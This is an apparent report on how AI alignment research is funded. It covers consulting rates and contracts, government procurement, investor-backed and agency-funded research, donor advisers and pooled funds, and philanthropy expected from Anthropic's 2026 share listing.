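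A fee can change who decides how money is spent, even if it adds no new money. A think tank's director knows which questions are holding up the next report, while a grantmaker has to guess which technical work would help. This matters in 2026 because grantmakers have little time, and few could spare any for a $40,000 question about thresholds. The director can make that decision instead and pay for the answer out of the think tank's general support.

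Repeat business can also make consultants more accountable than grantees. Muehlhauser preferred consultancies to open calls for proposals partly because a firm that depends on returning clients has more to lose by doing poor work. He acknowledged the risk that consultants would charge a lot for generic advice and smart slides justifying what a manager already planned to do, but hoped that clients would then stop hiring them.

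That discipline works best when the client has to give something up. A think tank that pays $40,000 from general support can't spend it on another analyst or an event, so its willingness to pay is good evidence that it values the advice. If a donor has earmarked the same $40,000 for consultants, the think tank loses nothing by spending it and has little reason to refuse a mediocre offer. Researchers who want to know whether their advice is worth buying should therefore ask which budget the fee comes from, and give more weight to a small contract paid from general support than to a large one paid from earmarked money.

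## Setting up and running paid technical consulting

To take an invented example, suppose a researcher has published on fine-tuning and hopes to sell advice on compute thresholds to a think tank.

### Winning and keeping clients

The researcher starts by choosing a question that buyers already ask. Tender notices, public consultations and the lists of open questions at the end of policy reports are good places to find one. In the example, the think tank is drafting a bill, and its staff keep asking at events whether developers could get round a threshold. Starting with research one already enjoys and then looking for a buyer is a mistake. It usually shows in early conversations, when people call the work interesting but can't name a decision that depends on it.

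Next, the researcher publishes a sample answer. In *EA needs consultancies*, Muehlhauser advises making samples quick for a client to judge, which probably means two pages with the answer at the top. The sample should cover a related question, such as the threshold in an existing law, so that the think tank still has a reason to pay for an answer to its own question. If other researchers praise the sample but nobody who works on policy replies, the researcher probably wrote it for the wrong readers.

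The person who likes the sample may not control any money. At a small think tank the director may decide alone, while a government team usually has to go through a purchasing department. By the second call, the researcher should ask which budget the money would come from and who approves the spending. A contact who keeps arranging friendly calls but never mentions a sum, a date or a colleague with a budget is unlikely to buy anything.

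Freelancers are also less convenient for clients than firms are, because the client has to check and manage each one. Muehlhauser suggests joining an existing consultancy, though he knew of very few such jobs in 2021. A researcher can also work as a subcontractor for a firm that already has the client.

Once the right person is interested, the two sides agree on scope, price, deadline and the right to publish. In the example, the researcher offers a five-page memo on whether three named methods would let a developer stay below the draft threshold. The memo will take 15 days of work and cost $18,000, with half due on signing. The client will have it in five weeks and can ask for one round of corrections. Agreeing to "advise on technical questions" for the same price would be a mistake, because the client could keep sending questions and the researcher would have no grounds to refuse. The first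 sign of trouble is often a small request for extra work without extra pay.

It also helps to write down what the researcher won't do, so that clients know before signing. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, a page on the research group's income, Epoch might estimate how many developers a compute threshold would affect, but it doesn't recommend policies.

The right to publish is easiest to get at the same stage, while the client still wants something from the researcher. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and general findings after an agreed delay, leaving out the client's name and draft. *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI's policy page, sets stricter terms. The organization keeps the right to publish insights that reveal nothing confidential and has turned down contracts that restricted its rights. It signs non-disclosure agreements and often can't discuss its tests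 of unreleased models, but it won't accept limits on what it says about publicly available ones. A consultant who gives up publication entirely also loses a work sample to show the next client.

About a third of the way through the work, the researcher should send the client a one-page provisional answer, because a misunderstanding is much easier to fix on day 5 than on day 15. If the think tank's lawyer replies that the bill now counts computation differently, the researcher still has ten days to deal with it. Silence is more worrying, because the client may have already made the decision. After delivery, the researcher will learn more by asking what the client did with the memo than by asking whether they liked it.

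A consultant should start looking for a second client while the first contract is still running. A sale can take longer than the work, so a consultant who waits until the first contract ends may go months without income. A full calendar with no proposals awaiting an answer is the warning sign. A consultant with one large client may not notice the problem for years. If 60 of a consultant's 100 paid days come from the same think tank, losing it cuts a yearly income of $120,000 to $48,000.

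### What a day rate buys

Suppose a researcher needs $120,000 a year, has 220 working days and charges $1,200 a day. They have to bill clients for 100 days. If each billed day also requires half a day of unpaid selling and administration, that takes another 50 days and leaves 70 for research, a little under a third of the working year. At $2,000 a day, they bill 60 days and spend 30 on unpaid work, which leaves 130 for research.

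More generally, if the researcher needs N dollars a year, charges r dollars a day and does u days of unpaid work for each billed day, then:

research days = 220 − (1 + u) × N ÷ r

If each billed day requires half a day of unpaid work, a researcher charging about $818 a day could earn $120,000 but would have no time left for research. The table shows how the time left for research changes with the rate and the amount of unpaid work.

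| Day rate | Days billed | Research days if each billed day costs a quarter of a day unpaid | Half a day unpaid | A whole day unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | 150 | 32 | none | none |
| $1,200 | 100 | 95 | 70 | 20 |
| $1,600 | 75 | 126 | 107 | 70 |
| $2,000 | 60 | 145 | 130 | 100 |

Half a day of unbilled work per billed day is plausible for jobs of about 15 days. If a proposal takes two days and one in three succeeds, winning a contract takes six days of proposal writing on average. Invoices and paperwork add another day and a half, for a total of 7.5 unbilled days.

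Shorter jobs involve much more unpaid work per billed day. If a five-day job also took 7.5 days to win and administer, each billed day would require a day and a half of unpaid work. Earning $120,000 at $1,200 a day would then take 250 days, more than the researcher has. A newcomer who accepts many small jobs to build a reputation may therefore have no time for research in the first year.

Fixed prices add the risk that jobs will overrun without extra pay. If every job took a third longer than planned, the 100 billed days would take 133 days to deliver, and research time would fall from 70 days to 37. The $120,000 also has to cover insurance, equipment and any computing that clients don't pay for, so it is worth less than a salary of the same size.

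### Organisations that sell some of their research

Rethink Priorities was Muehlhauser's main example of a working consultancy, but clients supply only a small part of its income. According to its *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor’s Report* (2025), it earned $1.91 million in fees in 2024, about 9% of its $20.6 million total income. The share in 2023 was 8%. Almost all the rest came from gifts and grants.

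Various nonprofits paid the fees, mainly for research. These payments show more reliably than stated interest that nonprofits will pay for research, but they are little evidence of demand for technical advice on AI. RP also works on animal welfare and global health, and it doesn't break down the fees by subject. The totals include some projects that RP fiscally sponsors, which in 2024 included Epoch and Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models. Some of the fees may therefore have been for work by other groups.

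Even an established consultancy has little certainty about next year's fees. Most of RP's contracts start and end within a single year. At the end of 2024, it held about $176,000 in advance payments for work it hadn't yet delivered, and signed contracts were due to bring in another $445,000 in 2025. Together these came to about a third of its 2024 fees, so RP had to find the other two-thirds during 2025 to match its 2024 total.

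RP's fee income rose by 13% in 2024, but the cash it received from clients fell by 36%, largely because clients had paid for some of that year's work in advance. RP could also draw on grants, and its policy is to keep at least six months of budgeted expenses in its main account. For the invented researcher, six months of income would be $60,000, which is hard to save before the first contract.

RP also buys services. After its chief operating officer left in 2024 and set up a consulting business, RP paid the business $74,232 to help with the handover and manage projects during an employee's parental leave. The work was not technical research, but a former employer is a natural first client for technical consultants too, because it already knows their work.

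Research that no client commissions still depends on donations. Rethink Priorities' *2025 results* lists research on digital consciousness among the 2026 priorities that existing grants can't cover and that rely on individual donors. The team responsible could use another $2 million.

Epoch AI has a more commercial list of clients and collaborators, including the EU AI Office, the British government, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, and investors such as Bridgewater and Sequoia. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked with Epoch on a software engineering benchmark. One safety nonprofit may have bought technical work from another in this case, but Epoch doesn't state which listed projects were paid.

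Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid accidentally subsidising its clients, and it spends any profit on its mission, mainly on public research. Before accepting work, it considers whether the client will make important decisions about AI, what Epoch would learn, and whether it could publish the results with full editorial independence. It makes exceptions on publication for some sensitive government work. An individual consultant could ask much the same questions, although someone with no other income will find it harder to turn work down.

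Epoch does paid consulting but still gets most of its money from grants and donations. It records $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, apparently the first year's portion of the $68 million grant described earlier.

FAR.AI charges AI developers market rates where practical, but caps its income from them at 10% of its total revenue to protect its independence. To accept $1 million from developers, it therefore needs at least $9 million from other sources. If its other income halved, the amount it could take from developers would halve too, so consulting for AI companies under such a rule can't replace lost grants.

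It may, however, work for free for governments, standards bodies and nonprofits that share its aims, if it has time and the work clearly supports its mission. This makes sense for a charity with large grants, but it makes selling similar advice to the same organisations harder for an independent consultant.

### Government contracts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began buying outside work within months of opening. In January 2024 it awarded a £195,434 contract, without competition, to Pattern Labs, a company that evaluates AI security risks. The work covered cyber evaluations, analysis of safeguards and advice. By April the contract's value had risen by half to £293,151, according to the government's online register, Contracts Finder (2024). The contract ran for about twelve weeks, so the final sum would have been enough to pay four people roughly £1,200 a day each.

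Pattern Labs' three-month job led to more work. AISI hired the company again that September, for nine months and £459,875. DSIT (2024) says the company would agree precise requirements with AISI's researchers at the start, meet one of them every week and deliver results regularly. A separate DSIT notice lists £459,000 and the same dates for designing evaluations, which could be a second contract or the same one entered twice.

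AISI has also tried to attract more suppliers. DSIT (2025) describes a plan to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace", partly by contracting partners to help develop evaluations.

RP's British subsidiary won a much larger contract in July 2025. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), its initial value was £2.5 million and its total value £5 million. Even the initial value is more than RP earned from all its clients in 2024, so one buyer may now provide most of RP's fee income. RP could also pass some of the work to groups it sponsors.

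Unlike SaferAI's contract, this one attracted real competition. DSIT received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value for 10%. A bidder who scored ten percentage points higher than a rival on quality gained seven points overall. Under a common scoring formula, the rival would have had to charge about a third less to make up the difference. Newcomers, who often try to win work by charging less, would therefore have done better to focus on writing a stronger proposal.

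They would also have needed to know about the contract. DSIT bought through an existing government purchasing system for AI services, so it didn't publish an open call for bids. Suppliers have to join such systems before a suitable job comes up. This purchase and the Pattern Labs contracts raise the known total of government spending on such work from roughly $15 million to more than $22 million, although AISI may not use the full value of the RP contract.

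The EU also designed its tender for organisations. The forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists budgets of €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, €2 million for cyberattacks and €1.8 million for loss of control. FAR.AI's consortium won the first. Split equally among its six organisations over three years, the €1.8 million would give each €100,000 a year, enough for roughly one employee.

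The split is probably far from equal, and the leader has to coordinate everyone else. A small supplier can avoid coordinating others by taking one narrow part of the work. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, for example, the subcontractor Equistamp handles evaluation engineering.

SaferAI's review for DSIT is closer to what an individual could do. The contract was worth £63,542.92, or about $85,000 at an exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound, which equals roughly 71 days of work at $1,200 a day. One such contract would cover about 70% of the invented researcher's yearly needs. But DSIT chose an established organisation, so a contract like this isn't a realistic first job for most people.

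### Paying for research from an agency's profits

Consultants can also sell work unrelated to alignment and spend the profit on research. AE Studio, a machine learning consultancy with 160 staff, does this, according to its job advertisement *Alignment Scientist/Engineer*. The company's *AE and AI Alignment* says it first put its profits into research on brain-computer interfaces and later turned to alignment.

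This arrangement gives researchers unusual freedom, because a client who buys an app has no reason to care what the agency studies with the profit. The agency can choose subjects that no governance organisation would pay for. AE Studio, for example, studies self-other overlap, the idea that a model might deceive people less if it represented itself and others more similarly.

AE Studio doesn't publish the share of its profit that goes to research. In a hypothetical agency where each consultant brings in $30,000 of profit a year and a researcher costs $200,000, the profit from about seven consultants pays for one researcher. With 160 consultants, the agency could pay for 24 researchers if the owners kept nothing. If profit fell to $10,000 per consultant in a bad year, it could pay for eight. Profits vary much more than sales, so the researchers' jobs would be less secure than the consultants'.

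Outside funders now pay for some of AE Studio's alignment work. The company founded a nonprofit, the AI Alignment Foundation, whose research has received money from AISI, the Amaranth Foundation, Anthropic and others. On its website, AE Studio calls its alignment team "Independent and grant-funded". AE Studio's profits may have mattered most at the beginning, when they paid for results that other funders could later judge.

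AE Studio is also trying to sell to the US government. It advertises that three government marketplaces have deemed its work "awardable", including a product based on gradient routing, one of its alignment research subjects. Awardable status means agencies may buy the work, but doesn't mean any has.

An agency is a slow way to pay for research. AE Studio is ten years old, and its founders had to find clients, hire staff and manage projects before they had any profit to spend on research. Running an agency is a better fit for an entrepreneur who wants to support other people's research than for a researcher who wants time for their own.

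### Companies financed by investors

Investors can pay for research before it has customers, in return for part of the company. In late 2023, Eric made the case for investor-funded alignment companies in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*. He had co-founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company that raised about $80 million. His ideas included software for testing and monitoring language models, tools for interpretability research, and red-teaming, in which a customer pays people to try to make its model misbehave.

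The sums can be far larger than most grants. Eric said that quite a few companies monitoring machine learning models had raised about $50 million to $100 million each. Each had therefore raised more than the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave out in its entire existence.

Investors expect the company to become much more valuable, rather than to repay their money with interest. Suppose they pay $4 million for 20% of a new company, valuing it at $20 million. That would pay eight researchers $250,000 a year for two years. For the investors to make ten times their money, the company has to be worth $200 million, or more if later investors reduce their share. A consultancy with $400,000 in yearly profit would be worth only $8 million even at twenty times its profit. The founders therefore need a product they can sell to many customers without hiring another researcher for each one.

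Eric argued that donors' generosity doesn't limit the growth of such companies, and that the companies attract talented people who might not otherwise work on safety. He guessed, by comparison with finance and cybersecurity, that a mid to high single-digit percentage of all spending on AI would go on risk and compliance. If businesses spent $100 billion on AI, 5% for risk and compliance would be $5 billion. Most of that would probably pay for ordinary reliability and legal compliance, and Eric acknowledged that many start-ups would have to begin with short-term concerns. Customers give quick feedback on whether a tool works, but only for the models they use today.

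Someone from Apollo Research replied that a company can start with good intentions and drift away from them. If it builds a product to subsidise safety research, it may keep moving its best people to the product because it needs the product to survive. Likewise, a company set up to evaluate the most advanced models may find that only a few developers build them, while many other businesses would pay for tests of much less dangerous systems. Each decision can seem sensible at the time, but eventually some of the investors and employees may have joined only for the product.

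How investors get their money back can also affect the research. A large AI company might buy an alignment start-up for its staff or methods, which gives the start-up a reason to keep discoveries secret. Investors can also spread their risk across many companies, while each founder depends on one. A fund that backs thirty companies can do well if one of them succeeds.

Another commenter replied to Apollo's objections that alignment researchers would of course do better work without worrying about profit, but someone else would have to pay for it. That was a fair reply in late 2023, a few months after the LTFF put approved grants on hold. It is much weaker in late 2026, at least for researchers the large funders know. A founder who could get a two-year grant for the same work should have a reason other than a shortage of grants to take investors' money.

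Eric recommended registering as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose alongside investors' returns. This gives the directors some protection if they turn down profitable work, but they still have to pay salaries. Both Eric and his critic recognised that a product whose sales depend on the safety work is a more reliable safeguard. Monitoring for dangerous behaviour might qualify if customers want to detect the same failures that worry alignment researchers.

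Eric also warned that evaluation companies would have to compete with nonprofits offering free services. Epoch and FAR.AI lessen this problem by charging companies commercial rates.

### Research that fits around clients

A consultant can most easily sustain research that comes in short pieces and uses established methods, such as measuring how much computation went into a model, testing a safeguard or reviewing a company's risk assessment. Even if the client keeps the results private, the researcher may come away with better software or a question worth studying. A consultant who specialises in one kind of test can reuse much of the work, so later jobs should take less time.

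Agent foundations, basic interpretability and new training methods usually need longer uninterrupted stretches. The invented researcher's 70 research days make 14 working weeks if taken in a single block, but only about a day and a half a week if clients spread their work over the year. Someone who needs a day to get back into a difficult proof would lose most of that time. If the researcher charged $2,000 a day, the block would be 26 weeks, which is enough for serious theoretical work if the clients will wait.

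Consultants can keep uninterrupted time for research by taking client work only in certain months. This rules out contracts that require testing on demand, like the EU's, or weekly meetings, like the one Pattern Labs had. It also requires clients who want a particular person enough to wait for them. Those clients are also the most likely to pay $2,000 a day, so consulting probably works best for theorists who already have a reputation in something more practical.

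## Raising money from wealthy donors through dedicated field-builders

Researchers who apply for grants or sell consulting have to raise the money themselves. Neither approach reaches wealthy people who have never funded research, because they publish no application form and have no technical question to pay for. Field-builders, who work to enlarge a research field without doing the research, are usually the ones who reach these people. Some field-builders run courses or events, while others raise money from donors and direct it to researchers.

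Researchers are rarely good at courting donors. Courting one can take months of meetings and still bring in nothing. A researcher raising money for their own laboratory also has a reason not to tell a donor when a rival laboratory deserves the money more.

Donors can rarely judge the research. Oliver Habryka, who launched the shared funding platform Lightcone Commons in July 2026, argues that applicants have reason to oversell themselves and that outsiders can't easily tell how much more money an organisation could use. He says many rich people respond by asking relatives or old friends to manage their giving. Habryka was promoting his own platform, but the wealthy people who reportedly approached AI safety professors in 2023 seem to have had the same difficulty.

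### From the first meeting to the report

Most donors come through people they already trust. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich people on what to fund, held group events for finance professionals in December 2024 and for employees of a technology company in February 2025. It promises people who introduce donors that it will follow the introducer's wishes about how to approach them. Cold approaches work badly with people who have just become rich. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the charity Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that anyone who can get such a person's email address will be "knocking down their door".

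On a first call, the field-builder finds out how much the donor might give, when they can give it, what they care about and whether they want publicity. The easiest mistake is to assume that the donor shares the field-builder's priorities. A donor who worries about children using chatbots may politely accept a list of interpretability grants, fund them once and never give again.

Many donors want to learn about a subject before they commit to it. Coefficient Giving's *Learning journeys* describes a philanthropist who asked in early 2025 about moving into global health. After an initial call, Coefficient's staff wrote a syllabus and ran eight sessions with their own and outside experts, adjusting the later ones as the donor's priorities became clearer. They then recommended a set of grants for Coefficient to manage. The same steps should work for alignment, but the donor has to rely more on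 the adviser's judgement because nobody can count the catastrophes a grant has prevented.

The field-builder then proposes how to divide the money. A donor giving $1 million a year might put $400,000 into a pooled fund and $450,000 into three named research groups, and keep $150,000 for urgent requests. The donor could get to know those three groups well without having to assess thirty.

Before recommending a group, the field-builder checks what the group has produced, what other funders have promised and what extra money would change. Longview looks for projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund in full, that can only take money from certain donors (such as those in a particular country), or that need a wider mix of supporters. It says a gift that fills one of these gaps can be several times more valuable than another gift from the existing donors. Longview has an interest in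 saying so, but Todd described much the same gaps in 2024.

Closing a gift requires agreement on the amount, the date, the recipient and who sends the payment. According to Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios*, outside donors can pay recipients themselves or have Coefficient handle the contracts, payments and reporting. One private donor works with Coefficient on AI safety and farm animal welfare, and decides on each grant individually.

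Pledged money may not arrive. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that this funding seems not to have materialised and that the figure no longer appears on the foundation's website. Lightcone Commons gives donors two months to pay after they lock in their grants, and bars those who miss the deadline from all later rounds.

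Afterwards, the field-builder tells the donor what the recipients did, ideally including which grants failed. A donor who reads only about successes can't judge how good the field-builder's advice is, and may stop giving if they hear about a failure from someone else.

### Advice, pooled funds and shared evaluation

A donor adviser recommends grants and leaves the final choice to the donor. A pooled fund takes money from several donors and chooses the grants for them. With shared evaluation, donors read the same assessments, decide whose judgement to follow and split the cost of projects they agree on. The table shows the main examples, mostly as of 1 November 2026.

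| Organisation | Form | Smallest gift | Fee | Staff | Money moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Advice and private funds | $1 million a year for full advice, $100,000 for the private funds | None for advice | 37, about half on AI | Over $75 million in 2025, all causes |
| Coefficient Giving, for outside donors | Advice and pooled funds | About $250,000 a year | None for advice | No separate figure | Over $300 million by late 2025, mostly for global health |
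| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund | No figure | No figure | 12 | Over $60 million in 2026 by August |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund | No figure | No figure | About 1 | Over $30 million raised since 2023 |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared evaluation | About $50,000 in a round | 5% | 15 part-time evaluators | About $45 million expected from the first round |

The sums are hard to compare because the organisations count differently. Longview reported a 2025 total of over $50 million in one post. A staff member later put it at over $60 million, and a job advertisement listed it as over $75 million. The first figure probably dates from before the end of the year. None of these figures shows how much the donors would have given to the same causes without Longview.

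Longview's advice is free to donors because other donors pay for it. Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended a $15.2 million grant for Longview's running costs, and Open Philanthropy lists four other grants for the same purpose, worth about $4.0 million. Moskovitz and Tuna have therefore been paying for advice to other rich people. This makes sense if free advice brings in donors who would be put off by a fee, but it also makes Longview depend on a funder whose judgement its clients may want to check.

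Coefficient began formally offering free advice to outside donors in November 2025. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), Berger said there was no firm minimum gift, but that Coefficient would focus on major donors, especially those willing to fund work that is complicated or hard to explain. Coefficient Giving's *Partner With Us* also lists help with budgets, legal arrangements and hiring. In October 2026 Coefficient put Joe Huston in charge of expanding the advisory work. Its record with outside donors is impressive but comes mainly from global health, where results are easier to measure, so it is much weaker evidence that Coefficient can persuade strangers to pay for alignment.

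Pooled funds save each donor from hiring staff. Anna McKelvey, a donor who joined a pooled effort against lead poisoning, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that donors who give together don't compete for the same talent or do "double work". Astralis pools money from well over a dozen donors in several countries, none of whom dominates.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is very cheap to run, with roughly one full-time employee. JueYan Zhang, who used to work at the asset manager BlackRock, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps, and it has since made more than 150 grants. Outsiders can't see much of what it pays for. Manifund's Trace database gives an estimated total of $47 million for the fund's giving and itemises only 9% of it. The fund has no formal process for applying or donating, and donors have to rely mostly on their trust in Zhang.

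Lightcone Commons adapts the S-Process that SFF uses, so that any number of donors can take part. Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one donor has $9 million to give and another has $1 million, and both want a project to get at least $100,000. The first pays $90,000 and the second pays $10,000. If only the smaller donor thinks the project should get $150,000, that donor pays the extra $50,000 alone. Donors gain nothing by waiting for each other to go first, and they can't veto each other's grants.

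The platform charges 5% on top of the grants, with discounts for donors who give large amounts. On $1 million of grants, the full fee is $50,000, of which $30,000 goes to the platform and $20,000 to the evaluators. Habryka estimates that a round takes donors two or three hours if they bring their own evaluator, about ten if they have to decide which evaluators to trust, and about fifty if they want to choose projects personally.

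Paying evaluators a share of the money they direct gives them a reason to earn donors' trust, but it also discourages them from saying that money should wait for better projects. If the 15 evaluators directed equal shares of $45 million at the full rate, each would earn $60,000. An evaluator who advised leaving $1 million of their share unspent would earn $20,000 less.

Tallinn offered the first round $10 million on condition that other funders gave $10 million. Such a condition can be very persuasive when pledges are just short of the threshold, because a donor who gives the last $500,000 releases the full $10 million. The tentative list at launch already had about $14.3 million from other funders, so by then the condition gave new donors little extra reason to join.

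That list also suggests that the platform began mostly with money already in the field. About $19 million of the $24.3 million came from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the LTFF and its offshoot, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. New donors gave at most $5.3 million, or 22%. Even if the platform didn't bring the $19 million into the field, it could have improved how that money was spent. The expected total has since risen to about $45 million, and Lightcone Commons no longer publishes how much most of the funders are giving.

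### When a fundraiser is worth the cost

Suppose a fundraiser costs $200,000 a year and brings in $2 million for alignment research. That looks like a tenfold return, but some of the donors would have given to the field anyway. Only additional money counts, meaning money that would not have gone to alignment without the fundraiser:

net gain = additional share × money raised − cost

If a quarter of the $2 million is additional, the fundraiser adds $500,000 at a cost of $200,000, for a net gain of $300,000. The break-even share is 10%, or $200,000.

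| Additional share | Net gain from raising $2 million | Net gain from raising $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$100,000 | −$150,000 |
| 10% | $0 | −$100,000 |
| 25% | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| 50% | $800,000 | $300,000 |

The same test works for a whole organisation. If Longview's 37 staff cost $200,000 each per year, it would spend $7.4 million a year. It moved $75 million in 2025, so it too would break even at about 10%.

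The additional share is the hard part to estimate. Field-builders can estimate it better if they ask donors at the first meeting what they already plan to give, and record the answer. A gift that would otherwise have reached alignment through another adviser adds nothing, while a gift that arrives a year early adds a little. Money that the donor would have kept or given to another cause is additional for alignment, although any other cause that would have received it loses out.

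Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, has studied this question more carefully than most fundraisers. Its *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* estimates that each dollar the organization spent caused about $6 of donations to highly effective charities. The equivalent figure for the invented fundraiser is $2.50. For the fundraiser to match Giving What We Can, 60% of the $2 million would have to be additional.

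Coefficient Giving also estimates an average ratio of six to one, after adjustments, across the fundraising groups it supports, with some near ten to one. These figures vary with the method and period. One writer of Giving What We Can's first evaluation recalls that it estimated a ratio of 30 to one for 2020 to 2022. Giving What We Can's *Understanding and improving our impact is core to our work* now gives seven to one. All of these estimates come from groups that raise money or pay others to do so, and they cover several causes, so they are weak evidence about fundraising for alignment.

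The evidence on big gifts is less encouraging. Giving What We Can's *Non-pledge donations 2023–2024* excludes donors from its calculations in any year when they gave more than $140,000, because the major donors it surveyed said the organization had not influenced their giving. Suppose the invented fundraiser's $2 million consists of a $1.5 million gift that would have come anyway and $500,000 that would not. The additional share is still 25%, but none of it comes from the largest gift. An adviser who spends months with one donor may well have more influence than Giving What We Can had on these donors, who had not taken its pledge.

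Average returns can also mislead anyone deciding whether to hire another fundraiser. A commenter on Coefficient's figures argued that if the ratio were really six to one, fundraising groups would be drastically underfunded, since anything above one to one would be worth paying for. A Coefficient employee replied that a group can have an excellent average return while the next dollar it spends raises less than a dollar.

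Suppose a second fundraiser, who also costs $200,000, can only approach donors the first one passed over, and raises $500,000. If a quarter of that, $125,000, is additional, the field loses $75,000 by hiring the second fundraiser. The two would still look good on average, because together they would bring in $625,000 of additional money for $400,000. The commenter thought returns fall only gradually as fundraising groups expand. That seems doubtful for a field where three people supplied most of the money in 2024, but much more plausible once there are thousands of new millionaires to approach.

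### The money from Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL. That averages $16 billion each, and the total is about 60 times what the main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026.

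In early 2026 Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the same pledge at $37.8 billion. The pledge has tripled in value since then only because the company's value rose, and it would shrink if the company's value fell. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the shares closed 17.1% above the offer price on their first day and fell by as much as 10% before trading opened the next morning. A 10% fall would cut the value of the pledge by about $13 billion, equal to seven years of AI safety funding at the 2026 rate.

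The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the offer valuation, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic says the fund's stake will increase as the company grows. Anthropic matches employees' gifts of equity with its own shares, so a fundraiser who persuades an employee to give stock may also be directing some of the company's money.

Most of this wealth isn't available yet. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* says employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, they have to schedule each sale at least 30 days in advance, or 60 days for many of them. Before tax and at a constant share price, an employee with $5 million in shares could have raised $500,000 on the first day and could raise another $1.75 million after the results.

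Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, written before the listing, explains that the prospectus releases existing holders' shares in stages. Up to 316 million became available on the first trading day, and up to 1.7 billion will follow after the annual results for 2026. The co-founders must hold most of their stock for 365 days. A research group that hired staff in January 2027 relying on a founder's promise would therefore need other money for most of the year.

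Even a completed gift may not reach a researcher for some time. Anthropic works with companies such as Daffy that offer donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts. Donors get the tax deduction when they pay money in and can decide later who should receive it. A fundraiser who counts the payment as money for alignment may be mistaken, since it could take years to reach the field or go to another cause.

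Little of the new wealth is definitely committed to alignment. The Associated Press reports no sum set aside for alignment in the founders' pledge, the Public Benefit Fund or the employees' plans. It reports that at least one co-founder will give to Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children, but mentions no other specific gift.

Some of the money is likely to go to alignment. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, has written that many of its employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to outside groups that review the company. Moskovitz, already the field's largest donor, was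 an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025.

If 1% of the founders' pledge went to alignment over ten years, it would provide $112 million a year, less than Longview hoped to move in 2026. At 10%, it would provide $1.12 billion a year, similar to Coefficient's expected AI commitments for 2026. People outside the company have little basis for choosing between these figures.

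Jeff Kaufman, a director at SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that donors who expect a lot of money to arrive next year should give sooner, because a dollar does more before then. For alignment, this is a reason to pay now for the people who will assess the later grants. Kaufman also thought that even if the whole industry collapsed, nobody could reclaim gifts of honestly earned Anthropic shares the way FTX's administrators reclaimed some of its donations. Researchers could still lose donations that had been promised but not yet made.

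### Objections to the field-builder's role

A few advisers could decide which researchers a generation of donors ever hears about. Shorb thinks that relationships with advisers may matter more to his charity than knowing Anthropic employees. The advisers are hard to reach, too. Longview mostly finds recipients through its own research, and Macroscopic, which offers some advice to donors as well as making grants, doesn't respond to most proposals. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Whether or not she is right about the motive, a donor who relies on Coefficient's list is unlikely to find her group on it. (Whether money from Anthropic could silence the company's critics is a further worry.)

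Without advisers, though, many donors would turn to friends and relatives, who are also gatekeepers and know less about the research. Lightcone Commons lets donors read every application and bring their own evaluators. Longview says its AI team supported underfunded areas in 2025, such as US policy advocacy. Astralis is a different kind of counterweight because it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Transformer had listed Astralis as a likely beneficiary of Anthropic employees' giving, but it can't accept their gifts under that policy.

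These alternatives are not fully independent. Caleb Parikh is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, led the LTFF and advises its successor, so researchers whose work he dislikes may face his opinion at several funders. A donor can reduce this problem by paying for one evaluator from outside these funders. At the platform's usual rate, an evaluator who directed $1 million would cost $20,000.

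Fundraisers for different causes also compete for the same donors. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has been building a supply chain for mobile phones so that it can grow quickly if AI money arrives. Animal charities are hoping for large gifts too. Alignment groups also compete with each other, which makes it easy to count the same gift twice. If two advisers work with a donor who gives $1 million, both may claim credit for the full amount, although the field has received only $1 million and has paid for both advisers' work.

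The number of donors is growing, which should ease the competition. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the valuations of leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, 20 times what the main AI safety funders expected to give that year. But donors often don't follow through on their intentions, and the historian Benjamin Soskis says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Fundraisers will probably compete fiercely for Anthropic's seven co-founders, whom they can all name, and much less for its 5,300 employees.

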